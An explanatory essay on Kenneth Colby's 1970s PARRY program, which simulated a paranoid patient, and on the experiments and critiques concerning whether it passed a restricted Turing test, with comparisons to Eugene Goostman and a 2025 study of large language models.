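# Kenneth Colby's PARRY and the debate over the Turing test

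## What was PARRY, and what did Turing propose?

PARRY was a computer program of the early 1970s that simulated a paranoid patient answering a psychiatrist's typed questions. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote it at Stanford University. It became well known because expert judges did no better than chance at telling its interviews from those of real patients. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited it as an early program that passed a restricted Turing test, a version of Alan Turing's test for machines in which the topic, the role or the judge's questions are limited in advance.

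Colby (1920–2001) trained in medicine at Yale and practised psychoanalysis before he lost faith in it. According to *Kenneth Mark Colby*, a University of California memorial notice, he complained that analysts' case reports mixed fact with invention so thoroughly that they could not serve as scientific data. In the early 1960s he joined Stanford's computer science department, convinced that computer models offered a more scientific way to study the mind and its disorders.

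Paranoia suited this plan because theories of it were plentiful but hard to test. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) introduced PARRY in *Artificial Paranoia*, where they objected that most of these theories were not explicit enough for anyone to say which observations would count against them. A program has to be explicit to run, and researchers can compare its replies with a patient's. The psychiatric interview was an obvious place to make the comparison because psychiatrists diagnose paranoia there and agree far more about the general label "paranoid" than about its subtypes. In the studies the paper mentions, they agreed on the general label in 80 to 95 per cent of cases. Colby and his colleagues used "paranoid" to describe a way of thinking, feeling and acting marked by delusions of malevolence, that is, false beliefs that other people intend harm.

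The team would call the simulation a success if psychiatrists could not distinguish the program from its human counterpart in such an interview. Colby called this kind of trial an indistinguishability test, and he and his colleagues based theirs on a game that Turing had described twenty years earlier.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started with the question of whether machines can think, then replaced it. He wrote that answering it by studying how people normally use the words "machine" and "think" would reduce the matter to an opinion poll, which he found absurd. He proposed a game for three players instead. A man and a woman answer written questions from an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and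 Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

People who speak of the Turing test today usually mean a simpler arrangement. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator answer correctly, while the machine succeeds by causing a mistake. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The encyclopedia treats those figures as a forecast rather than part of the test, since an experimenter can lengthen the questioning or require a different error rate.

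Colby thought that readers had confused two games, and he partly blamed Turing. In *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter for his book on PARRY, he distinguished them by what the judge has to decide. In the first game, judges answer the "woman-question" by deciding which interviewee is the woman. Some judges interview a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, while others interview a woman and a computer programmed to imitate one. Colby assumed that nobody tells the judges about the computer, though he noted that Turing does not specify this. In the second game, which people usually call Turing's test, judges answer the machine question by deciding which interviewee is the machine. Judges who know that a machine is present can try to expose it with trick questions, which they would have no reason to ask if they believed that both interviewees were human.

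Colby found Turing's games unsatisfactory as experimental designs because there are no recognised experts on womanliness, the judge can only answer yes or no, and a man's skill at deception confounds the result. He also doubted that asking only whether a respondent was a machine would teach him much about how to improve a model. Psychiatrists, at least, were certified experts on paranoia and could rate it by degree.

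### How PARRY 1 worked

Colby's team gave the program the life story of an invented man. He is a single, 28-year-old post office clerk who is touchy about his looks, family, religion, education and sex. He bets on horses. Some months ago he accused a bookie of not paying out on a bet and beat him up. Afterwards he realized that bookies pay protection money to the underworld, and that this one might have him injured or killed. He is eager to tell the story to a listener who does not threaten him, and he drops hints to find out whether the interviewer is a threat.

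An interviewer could type anything in ordinary English, one sentence at a time. The program searched the sentence for patterns of words and phrases and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral (Colby and Hilf, 1972, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*). Malevolence included humiliation, whether open ("You are mentally ill") or implied (a question about the patient's sex life); subjugation ("You belong in a hospital"); and physical threats, such as talk of electric shock or the question "Does the Mafia know you are here?" Offers of help and expressions of belief counted as benevolent. The model's central hypothesis was that a paranoid listener, unlike an ordinary one, first searches every remark for hostile intent.

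The program searched in a fixed order, first for a suggestion that the patient was mentally ill, then for a reference to his delusions, then for a sensitive subject, then for what Colby called a "flare", and then for a remark about the relation between interviewer and patient. A flare was a topic linked to the Mafia by a chain of association. Horse racing was a weak flare, bookies a stronger one and gangsters stronger still. Each flare had a few statements of its own and a pointer to another flare, so an interviewer who followed the hints would move from horse racing towards organised crime.

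After classing the sentence, the program adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, each on a scale from 0 to 20. Physical threats raised fear, humiliation and subjugation raised anger, and a rise in either raised mistrust as well. The size of a rise depended on how much room the scale had left:

new level = old level + fraction × (20 − old level)

An insult with a fraction of one half would raise anger from 0 to 10, but if anger were already at 10, it would rise only to 15. After each exchange in which the interviewer gave no offence, anger fell by 1 point, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. Ten points of anger would therefore take ten calm exchanges to disappear, while ten points of mistrust would take two hundred, far more than any interview contained. Each fright or insult also raised the minimum level of mistrust. Colby and colleagues admitted that they had chosen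 the numbers somewhat arbitrarily, to represent the traits of one imaginary patient rather than to measure paranoia in general.

In the last step, PARRY 1 selected a reply that the programmers had written in advance, from a list that depended on the class of the input, the topic and the three levels. In a few cases it inserted the current topic into a ready-made sentence. When anger was high, it chose from a list of counter-attacks such as "Do you know what you are doing?" When fear was high, it gave evasive replies or asked suspicious questions about the interviewer's motives, and when fear was extreme, it typed "Bye" and stopped accepting English input. When both levels were low, it answered factual questions from its stored biography.

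Because the levels carried over from one exchange to the next, the same remark could have opposite effects at different points in an interview. A compliment calmed the simulated patient when mistrust was low or moderate but angered him when it was high, as if the interviewer were trying to buy him off. In one of the team's demonstration interviews, the interviewer expresses doubt about the Mafia story and later apologises, and PARRY replies, "Forget the excuses, you guys are all alike."

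*The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), another draft chapter of Colby's book, describes some further rules. The program removed each reply from its list after using it, to avoid repeating itself. When a list ran out, the program asked to change the subject, and when it ran out of those replies too, it ended the interview. It also scanned its own replies, and if one mentioned a frightening topic, fear rose slightly, though less than if the interviewer had brought the topic up.

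PARRY's best-known predecessor, ELIZA, was a general conversation program that followed a separate script, as *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* explains. In its most famous script, DOCTOR, it played a "Rogerian" therapist, the kind who largely reflects a client's own words back, whereas PARRY played a patient. ELIZA had nothing like PARRY's running levels of fear and anger.

### What PARRY 1 did when it recognised nothing

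PARRY 1 had no grammar and relied on key words, so it failed to recognise many ordinary sentences. Colby and Hilf write that it could then ask about the interviewer's intention ("What do you mean?"), continue the current topic, or introduce a new one. The choice depended on its levels of feeling and the conversation so far. If a flare topic was open, the program produced the next statement on that topic. If fear was high, it might answer an unrecognised question with "You pry too much" and an unrecognised statement with "Who are you really?" If no story was under way and no feeling was strong, it gave a noncommittal reply such as "Well, I don't know."

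In a demonstration interview printed by Colby and colleagues, the program tells the story of the fight with the bookie, and the interviewer asks whether the bookie got even. The program cannot interpret the question, but "gangsters" comes after "bookies" in its chain of topics, so it answers "No one has any power over gangsters." A reader who did not know the mechanism could easily take this for a fearful man's evasion. Elsewhere the program refuses to discuss the Mafia, and the interviewer replies "That is OK with me." The program finds no significant words in this sentence, and because its fear and mistrust are high, it responds "That means to me you are in with the others."

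The 1971 paper openly states that the fallback replies were there to "support an imitation of paranoia", and that unrecognised input is less of a problem when the simulated patient has, in a sense, a one-track mind. It adds that a paranoid person scanning for alarming words tends to ignore their context, which suited a program that could not follow context. Colby was more candid in *The Central Processes of the Model*, where he wrote that when the program ignored a question and returned to an earlier preoccupation, its apparent rigidity came from its failure to understand language, not from the paranoid processes it was supposed to model. He considered this a deficiency that better language comprehension would fix. His critics saw it as a reason to doubt the tests, since a non sequitur could pass as a symptom.

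### The weak and strong versions

Colby's group ran two versions of PARRY 1. The strong version had a full set of delusions about the Mafia, and its fear and anger levels rose quickly. The weak version had no such delusions, started with fear and anger at their lowest levels, and reacted more slowly, so interviewers encountered suspicion and hints but no outright delusional claims.

Colby and colleagues asked the weak and strong versions the same opening questions and got the same replies until the interviewer asked, "Are you connected with the Mafia?" The weak version changed to a less threatening subject, replying "Racketeers do anything they want." The strong version answered "You know, they know me", and under further questioning claimed that the Mafia was spying on the patient and wanted to frame him. Both versions started every interview afresh. They modelled how a paranoid person behaves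 during the first half-hour or so interview, but not how he became paranoid.

### PARRY 2 and the theory of shame

PARRY 2 and PARRY 3 were more complex. Colby (1975) conceded in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that many early replies had followed rules of the form "see x, say y", so that "Hello" always produced "Hi". The newer program had two modules, one of which recognised language. This module still used no grammar, but it rewrote the interviewer's sentence in stages, replacing words with synonyms and broader classes, until the result matched a stored pattern completely or approximately. This let it skip words it did not know and often still recover the meaning.

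The other module, which decided how to respond, changed more. The response now depended on the program's beliefs, feelings and intentions as well as on the input. The beliefs included inferences about the interviewer, such as how competent and helpful he was, which built up over the interview, so the program could answer "Hello" in different ways. The replies were still canned. Colby considered this one of the model's major shortcomings and was trying to tie the wording more closely to the theory.

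In Colby's later theory, shame became the driving emotion. PARRY 1 had treated humiliation as a kind of attack, but a humiliating remark led directly to anger. In the later theory, a paranoid person tends to see himself as inadequate and therefore lives under the threat of shame. Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974), in *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions in a Model of Paranoia*, describe the paranoid mode as a modification of normal processes in which the person scans what others say for evidence of his own inadequacy, in order to avoid humiliation. Blaming other people serves the same purpose, because if the trouble comes from their malice, he has no failing of his own to be ashamed of. Colby predicted from this that a person who had become less sensitive to humiliation should use paranoid strategies less often. He considered that an advance on earlier accounts, which he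 thought too vague to test, and he named as a current rival the idea that paranoia is love transformed into hate.

Suppose an interviewer asks, "Are you always this way?" A friendly listener might hear only curiosity. According to Colby's theory, a paranoid listener may take the question as a hint that something is wrong with him, and fend off the shame by blaming the interviewer for asking.

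## What happened when experts tried to tell PARRY from real patients?

Colby's group tested PARRY on expert judges in five ways. The tests differed in what the judges knew and what they had to decide, but later accounts often merge the results into a single claim that psychiatrists could not tell the program from a patient. The first three tests used the same small set of interviews, and the psychiatrists who conducted those interviews did not know that a program might be answering.

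### Rating how paranoid PARRY seemed

In the first test, the researchers did not tell the judges that a computer was involved, because they wanted to avoid trick questions. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, adapted a design by Robert Abelson, who had proposed hiding the computer's presence from the judges and asking them to judge some ordinary characteristic, such as sex or age. Colby's team asked them to rate the degree of paranoia instead.

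Eight psychiatrists served as interview judges. Each interviewed a paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, one after the other, and half of them interviewed the patient first. A computer stored each message and then typed it out at a steady speed, which hid the sender's pace and hesitations. The team told the judges that they would be interviewing hospital patients. The judges knew that a computer was relaying the messages, and some suspected that it was doing more than that. After every reply, the judge rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed so far.

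The team then mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory. Thirty-three returned usable ratings. These protocol judges were not told about a computer until the experiment was over. Each read an interview with PARRY, an interview by the same psychiatrist with a paranoid patient, and a third interview with a patient who was not paranoid. The team included the third to check whether psychiatrists would see paranoia in any teletype interview. They did not, and almost all their ratings of the non-paranoid patients were zero.

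Of the 41 judges in the two groups, 15 gave PARRY the higher final rating, 20 gave it to the patient, and 6 rated them equally. The team set the ties aside and compared 15 out of 35, or 43 per cent, with the 50 per cent they would expect if program and patient seemed equally paranoid. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, and they concluded that PARRY was a good simulation of a paranoid patient.

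Judges rated the two versions of the program very differently. Among judges who did not give a tie, 11 of 13 rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patient, but only 4 of 22 said the same of the weak version. If the judges had been choosing at random, results this lopsided would turn up about twice in a hundred trials for the strong version and four times in a thousand for the weak one. So judges did separate each version from the patients on this scale. The combined figure was near the middle because judges tended to rate the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less.

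A second analysis, which used the ratings of individual replies, has the same problem. For each judge, the team ranked the ratings from both interviews together and calculated a score that would average zero if PARRY and the patient received high ratings equally often. The mean was −0.022, but the standard deviation was 1.68, where random ratings would have given 1. Colby and colleagues attributed the wide spread mainly to the contrast between the versions.

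The order of the ratings is better evidence for the model. Psychiatrists rated the program as more paranoid because it had been given delusions and higher starting levels of feeling, although they did not know there were two versions or even that there was a program. Colby stressed that the model could have failed here. He would have had no grounds for claiming success if experts had not found it paranoid or if their ratings had not followed the difference between the versions.

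### The monitor and the patients

PARRY had some help that the patients did not. When a judge interviewed the program, Sylvia Weber of Colby's team read each incoming message and retyped any that contained a misspelling or a character the program could not accept. She did not change PARRY's replies. Nobody checked the judges' typing when they interviewed patients, because the team did not think the difference mattered. Yet *Validation* describes programs of this kind as very sensitive to the slightest typing error. Without Weber, PARRY would presumably have misunderstood more and given more odd replies.

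The experiment also included very few patients. The 1971 memo reports four, one of whom took part four times, while *Validation* reports three, one of whom took part six times. Neither document explains the discrepancy, though the later figures add up to eight interviews if the other two patients took part once each. By either count, one patient supplied at least half of the human interviews. Some patients refused to take part or could not manage it, and the team left out interviews that a computer breakdown had cut short. The judges were therefore comparing PARRY with a few cooperative patients from one psychiatric ward.

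The interview judges gave their reasons aloud, and the recordings show how they dealt with PARRY's mistakes. One judge, interviewing the strong version, asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY answered "Shouldn't I be?" The judge remarked that his question hadn't worked very well. When he asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY answered that no one has any power over gangsters. The judge noticed that this did not follow, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He gave the reply a 2 and left his overall rating of the patient at 9, the maximum. Another judge, interviewing a real patient who said that paranoia had brought him to the hospital, thought the patient seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

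### The machine question

Colby's group later tested whether judges could tell the model from a real patient, partly to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in artificial intelligence. In a study reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a patient and the other with a computer model, and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong.

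Psychiatrists might know too little about computers to recognise one, so the team sent the same pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

In one of the published pairs of interviews, the human patient says that the Hell's Angels have a contract out for his death and that he wants to fight them with guns and knives. PARRY, which gives its name as Harold Smith, complains that people get on its nerves and talks about crooked gambling at a racetrack. A reader who expected the machine to sound more far-fetched would have chosen wrongly. Other clues point to the right answer. When the interviewer says that it is nice to have reassuring parents, the patient asks what he means by "reassuring", whereas PARRY, asked why people stare at it, replies "What about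 my looks?"

None of the judges in this test could follow up such a clue. The psychiatrists who asked the questions did not know that one interviewee was a machine, and the readers knew but could not ask it anything. Colby and Hilf accepted that this made the test easier. They wrote that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who conducted the interviews themselves, and that the 1971 program would fail such a test because of its "linguistic and conceptual limitations".

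### What a result near 50 per cent can establish

A sample of 41 psychiatrists gives only a rough estimate of how well psychiatrists in general would do. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in 95 per cent of samples. For a proportion p among n judges, the standard approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

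The psychiatrists were right 21 times out of 41, a proportion of 0.512 with a standard error of 0.078. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 15 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 67 per cent. For the computer scientists, it runs from 36 to 60 per cent.

Both intervals include 50 per cent, so the results are compatible with pure guessing, but also with a modest ability to spot the program. If psychiatrists could really identify PARRY 60 per cent of the time, a sample of 41 would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Failing to find a difference in a study this small is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The figures do count against a high rate of success, such as three correct answers in four.

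To show that judges are close to guessing, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a departure from chance they would ignore, then collect enough answers for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that margin. For a margin of five percentage points on either side of 50 per cent, they would need nearly 400 answers, even if exactly half were correct.

In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) still took "some comfort" from the result. They cited the psychologist Paul Meehl's view that statistical tests are somewhat biased towards finding differences. That is a fair point about very large samples, in which even trivial differences become significant, but it is much less reassuring with 41 judges.

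The intervals also account only for chance in which judges replied. They do not account for the possibility that the 59 psychiatrists who did not answer would have performed differently, or that other interviews, with other patients, would have been easier to tell apart.

### Ratings on twelve scales

Colby's own objection to the machine question was that it did not show him how to improve the program. He preferred what he called the dimension question, in which judges rate both interviewees on several scales so that researchers can see where the two differ and by how much. He did not expect a perfect match, but he thought a good model of paranoia should resemble patients in the respects it was meant to simulate and should not show signs of another disorder.

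His team sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 randomly selected psychiatrists and divided them into three groups, each of which rated every reply on four scales. About forty psychiatrists rated each scale. This test did separate PARRY from the patients, on seven of the twelve scales:

| Result | Scales |
|---|---|
| PARRY significantly higher | failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust, suspiciousness |
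| Patients significantly higher | delusions |
| No significant difference | fear, ideas of reference, organic brain syndrome, depression, mania |

(Ideas of reference are beliefs that ordinary events or remarks refer to oneself, and organic brain syndrome was a term for mental impairment caused by physical damage or disease.)

The gap was widest for mistrust. PARRY seemed angrier and more suspicious than the real patients, yet its average rating for delusions was about half of theirs, 1.5 against 3.1. The weak version had no delusions to express, which may explain part of the difference. PARRY also scored higher for misunderstanding, disordered thought and bizarreness, which fits a program that often failed to interpret what the interviewer typed. Colby and Hilf concluded that its language comprehension had to improve.

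The result for organic brain syndrome was good news for the team, because three of the dozens of clinicians who tried the program during its development had diagnosed brain damage in early versions. Colby and colleagues traced the mistake to irrelevant replies that the program gave when it could not interpret the input, which made the simulated patient seem inattentive. The lack of a difference in depression and mania means less, since the judges did not agree significantly with one another on either scale.

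### RANDOM-PARRY

The fourth test checked the machine question itself. The team built RANDOM-PARRY, which gave PARRY's replies in random order, regardless of what the interviewer said. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the team paired the transcripts with interviews of real patients. The team then sent the pairs to 200 randomly selected psychiatrists and asked them both the machine question and the dimension question.

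Sixty-nine people answered the machine question, and 34 of them (49 per cent) were right, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 37 to 61 per cent. The interval that Colby and Hilf printed, 39 to 63 per cent, is for the 35 wrong answers. Psychiatrists reading the transcripts had been about as good at spotting a program that ignored every question as others had been at spotting PARRY.

In *Validation*, Colby concluded that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak." RANDOM-PARRY lacked the internal processes that were supposed to make PARRY a model of paranoia, and had only sentences that people had written to sound like a paranoid patient. If those sentences in random order could score 49 per cent, PARRY's 51 per cent cannot show that its internal processes made its replies convincing.

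The dimension question was more informative. Psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY significantly higher than the patients for failure to understand language, thought disorder and bizarreness. Colby placed the interviewees on a continuum from the patients to PARRY to RANDOM-PARRY, and took this as evidence that PARRY performed significantly better than the random version.

His figures support that claim for thought disorder and bizarreness. For failure to understand language, however, PARRY's advantage over RANDOM-PARRY, which replied without interpreting what the interviewer said, was not statistically significant. This was the scale most directly concerned with whether a reply showed any grasp of the question. Only 25 judges rated the random version, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

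Colby continued to support indistinguishability tests, but he argued that expert judges should give ratings on the dimensions relevant to the model. The builders could then use the results of each round to decide what to repair, and the next round to check whether the repair had worked.

### Live interviews with judges who knew

In 1974 Colby conceded that judges might well identify PARRY if a large number of experts were allowed to question it themselves, but he thought the effort would be out of proportion to what he would learn. *Can Psychiatrists Distinguish a Computer Simulation of Paranoia from the Real Thing?* (Heiser, Colby, Faught and colleagues, 1980) reported a small test of this kind. The judges conducted live interviews, knowing that either interviewee might be a computer. They were right five times and wrong five times.

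This test removed the main weakness of the earlier machine question, because the judges could now choose what to ask the program. But ten verdicts establish very little. The same calculation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 19 to 81 per cent, which includes both judges who are usually fooled and judges who pick out the program four times in five. At least nine verdicts would have had to be correct for the result to differ significantly from guessing, and judges with a true success rate of 80 per cent would usually get fewer than nine right.

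The number of people who gave those ten verdicts is also uncertain. Colby mentioned five psychiatrists in his 1981 account. If each gave two verdicts, the ten were not independent, and even that wide interval may be too narrow.

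## Did PARRY pass a Turing test, or did paranoia make the test too easy?

Colby claimed less for PARRY than popular accounts do, which often describe it as the first program to pass the Turing test. In *Modeling a Paranoid Mind* (1981), he wrote that PARRY had passed the closest approximation to Turing's test that any program had yet passed. In 1972, he and Hilf had conceded that PARRY 1 would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing interviewed it.

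The popular claim that PARRY passed a Turing test is defensible if it means a restricted test. PARRY did not face judges who were both free and inclined to ask it anything. Critics argued that the restrictions explained much of PARRY's success, because the judges had little reason to probe and the paranoid role excused bad answers.

### What the judges knew and felt able to ask

Robert Lindsay, one of the 1981 critics, compared Turing's judge with a psychiatrist interviewing PARRY. Turing's judge questions both the human and the machine, knows the rules, and has an ally in the human, who is trying to expose the machine. The psychiatrist may be talking to a real patient and has to avoid offending him.

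The patients in Colby's first experiment were not allies of this kind either. According to Colby and colleagues, the head of the ward invited them to take part in a study of psychiatric interviewing by teletype. They had no reason to try to prove they were human, and the judges had no reason to ask them to.

Colby had kept the judges uninformed to avoid trick questions. A judge can easily expose a program that cannot do arithmetic, for instance, but that failure does not show whether the theory of paranoia behind the program is any good. The 1971 paper states that the purpose was "not to play Turing's Game" of identifying the computer. This is a sound reason for the design, but it means that the first experiment cannot support the claim that PARRY passed Turing's test.

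Russell Revlin, another of the 1981 critics, objected that judges who do not know about a machine will excuse its oddities. One interview judge's recorded comments show how this could happen. While interviewing a real patient, he remarked that the man's answer had "a certain amount of appropriateness", unlike the previous patient's answers, and was at least not bizarre. Each judge interviewed one patient and one program, so the "previous patient" must have been PARRY. The judge had noticed a difference that might give a machine away, but because he believed both were patients, he treated it as a difference between two sick men.

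Revlin's objection does not apply to the live test of 1980, whose judges knew that they might be talking to a computer. That test is therefore the best evidence that PARRY passed, although it produced only ten verdicts. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered it a surprisingly severe test but argued that unspoken limits on the questions remained. The psychiatrists knew that one interviewee was a real and vulnerable person, so medical ethics discouraged them from toying with him or trying to confuse him. They also knew that they were testing a model of paranoia, which made many questions seem irrelevant. They therefore asked mostly what psychiatrists ask such patients, and Colby's team had spent years preparing PARRY for those questions.

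One judge did try something else, asking what the saying about not crying over spilled milk meant. PARRY answered that maybe it meant you had to watch out for the Mafia. The judge asked what the patient would do if he smelled burning in a cinema, and PARRY replied, "You know, they know me." When asked what the patient would do with a stamped, addressed letter found in the street, PARRY asked what else the judge wanted to know.

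None of these replies shows any understanding of the question. Dennett observed that they did not make the judge particularly suspicious, though they probably should have. He thought the evasion worked only because people expect a paranoid patient to be uncooperative. So PARRY's role still gave it an advantage, even after the judges were told about the computer and one of them was led to ask an awkward question.

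### How the role excused mistakes

Long before Turing, René Descartes proposed conversation as a way to detect machines. In a passage that Colby and colleagues quote, he argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words, and might even cry out when touched in a particular place, but could never reply appropriately to everything said in its presence. PARRY 1 fitted this description rather well. Certain words set off certain replies, and outside its prepared topics it could reply appropriately only by luck. But a judge can use Descartes's test only if he expects the human to reply appropriately.

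Psychiatrists did not always expect relevant answers from a paranoid patient. One judge put PARRY's non sequitur about gangsters down to defensiveness, and he had interpreted an earlier exchange similarly. When he asked why the patient had brought up the underworld, PARRY asked what information the judge had on it. The judge said the patient was being evasive about his own evasiveness, which in his experience was common in paranoia. Later he asked why the police had brought the patient to the hospital. PARRY answered "Cops don't do their job", and the judge rated the reply 9 out of 9 for paranoia.

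The weak version got similar but milder treatment. When a judge asked it to say something about itself, it said it had been to the racetrack a while back. The judge found the reply hard to rate because it contained so little information, and thought it might be guarded. Asked how it liked the hospital, PARRY said it did not communicate very much with others. By the end, the judge saw PARRY as a terse, guarded man whom questions sometimes angered, but a program with a small stock of short replies would have been terse whatever it was simulating.

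The judges were being reasonable, because real patients gave strange answers too. When one judge asked a patient what would help him now, the patient said he was getting sleepy and that "the number one guy" always had four and five letters in his last name. Another judge thought the same patient had gone off on a tangent when asked how he knew some drug dealers. An irrelevant reply was therefore weak evidence of a machine.

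Colby's team had found a more general form of the problem in informal experiments. Ordinary judges could not tell a person from a program with limited language understanding if the person joked, played games or otherwise departed from what the interviewer expected. Judges seem to rely on unspoken rules, such as that people will answer candidly and without sarcasm. The team offered this finding as a warning to people who are sure they can spot a program. It also supports the critics, because an interviewee who is supposed to be suspicious and evasive is allowed to break those rules from the start.

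Several of the 1981 commentaries made versions of this objection, including those by Carroll Izard and Masterson, by Joseph Agassi, and by Manfred Kochen, who illustrated his with dialogues that had gone wrong. The best-known version appeared earlier, in *Automating Psychotherapy* (1974), a letter by Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA. He announced a model of infantile autism that was cheap because it needed only a typewriter, not a computer. It responded to questions as he said an autistic patient would, by not answering.

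The joke relies on a caricature of autism, but its logic is sound. If the role requires silence, a machine that does nothing will be indistinguishable from the person it imitates, and nobody will learn anything about either from the test. How far this applies to PARRY depends on how much a program must do to play a paranoid patient.

### Did the role demand anything?

Colby replied that paranoid patients' talk is not a matter of "anything goes", and there is good evidence for this. *Validation* reports 94 per cent agreement among psychiatrists judging paranoia from teletyped interviews, without seeing a face or hearing a tone of voice. In Colby's first test, the judges also rated the strong version of PARRY as more paranoid than the weak one, a pattern that a silent typewriter could not have produced. To be rated as paranoid, PARRY had to say things that experts recognised as paranoid, and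 to say more of them when it was set to be more paranoid.

Colby also cited the early diagnoses of brain damage. He reasoned that if paranoia could excuse everything, those clinicians would have attributed the irrelevant replies to paranoia too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because all but three of the dozens of clinicians judged the model to be paranoid, even though its grasp of language was poor throughout. Colby and colleagues noted that much depended on how an interviewer phrased his remarks, so some of the others may have encountered fewer failures. Even so, the brain damage diagnoses are little evidence that irrelevant replies usually kept clinicians from judging the model paranoid.

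People can have brain damage too, so a clinician who diagnoses it has rejected PARRY as a model of paranoia without identifying it as a machine. Colby's reply therefore defends the ratings of paranoia much better than it defends the test of whether judges could tell PARRY from a person.

Psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY's random replies as stranger than the patients' replies, so Colby was right that they did not accept just anything as normal for a paranoid patient. Yet they could not identify RANDOM-PARRY as the machine. They could see that something was wrong with the replies, but not whether the cause was a disturbed mind or a computer.

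Colby concluded that asking judges to identify the machine was "too low a hurdle" for a model. Critics could say the same about the paranoid role, and his data do not settle how much each made the test too easy. The readers in that test could not ask questions, and they might also have done badly with random replies from an ordinary character, but the team did not try that.

Colby's team might have found out by using Abelson's original design, which they had adapted. Abelson wanted researchers to measure first how well judges could tell two people apart, and then to substitute the program for one of them. If judges could tell a man from a woman 70 per cent of the time, their success rate should stay at about 70 per cent when a program imitating the man replaced him. A rate of 90 per cent would mean that the program was exaggerating the man's traits.

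The corresponding baseline for PARRY would be healthy people pretending to be paranoid patients. If they could fool psychiatrists by answering from a list of prepared sentences without reading the questions, the role would be easy enough to explain PARRY's success, but if they were usually caught, PARRY's result would be more impressive. Without such a comparison, the most reasonable reading is that the role made it a good deal easier to pass as human, because RANDOM-PARRY had little else to rely on, but still required a recognisable display of paranoia.

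### Later programs with a persona

The chatbot Eugene Goostman used a different excuse. It played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine writing in a second language. In a 2014 University of Reading contest in London, it convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. The organisers announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test, because they treated Turing's forecast about the average interrogator as a pass mark of 30 per cent. One of its creators, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything.

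Goostman's judges knew they were looking for machines, so their task was closer to Turing's than the one Colby gave his first judges. But they could still attribute gaps in knowledge to the persona's youth and clumsy sentences to its poor English, much as PARRY's judges could attribute a failure to answer to suspicion.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested modern language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. The interrogators knew the purpose of the game and could ask anything. The human witnesses tried to be recognised as human. This design includes most of what Lindsay found missing from PARRY's tests.

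The persona still made a large difference. Jones and Bergen told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With those instructions, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance. When Jones and Bergen told the models to pass as human but gave them no character to play, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa to 38 per cent.

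This persona may also have lowered expectations, since a laconic young person need not write long or well-informed answers. But it excused fewer strange answers than PARRY's paranoia did. Colby's judges compared PARRY with patients they expected to be suspicious and strange, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators compared the models with ordinary students and paid online participants, and nobody had told them to expect answers that made no sense.

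Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA to check whether their interrogators could recognise a simple program. The interrogators mistook it for the human 23 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. RANDOM-PARRY had scored 51 per cent on the equivalent measure in Colby's test. By Colby's rule that a test is weak if a poor model can pass it, the 2025 test was much harder than his.

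## What does it show if a program cannot be told from a patient?

Suppose psychiatrists had questioned PARRY freely and had never been able to tell it from a patient. Someone might conclude that the program was a good simulation, that its theory of paranoia was true, or that it could think. Evidence for one of these conclusions may not support another. Colby claimed that PARRY was a good simulation, and he thought this gave slight support to the theory. His argument did not depend on whether PARRY could think.

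In 1971, Colby and colleagues complained about confusion over what Turing's test shows. Some people took it to prove that machines can think, while others took it to be a good test of a simulation. The confusion has continued among researchers who announced that their machines had passed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some claimed to have passed only a very restricted form of the test, but others declared that their machines could really think.

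### Birds, planes and simulations

Colby and colleagues called a simulation acceptable if it successfully imitated inputs and outputs according to some relevant test. For PARRY, the inputs were the interviewer's remarks and the outputs were the program's replies. They treated whether the program explained paranoia as a separate question.

Colby distinguished two kinds of equivalence. A program and a patient are functionally equivalent if they give similar replies to similar questions, and structurally equivalent if similar inner processes produce those replies. Functional equivalence does not prove structural equivalence. Colby's example was birds and planes, which both fly but by different means. Checking whether a program can be told from a patient was therefore a weak test of a theory but a proper test of a simulation.

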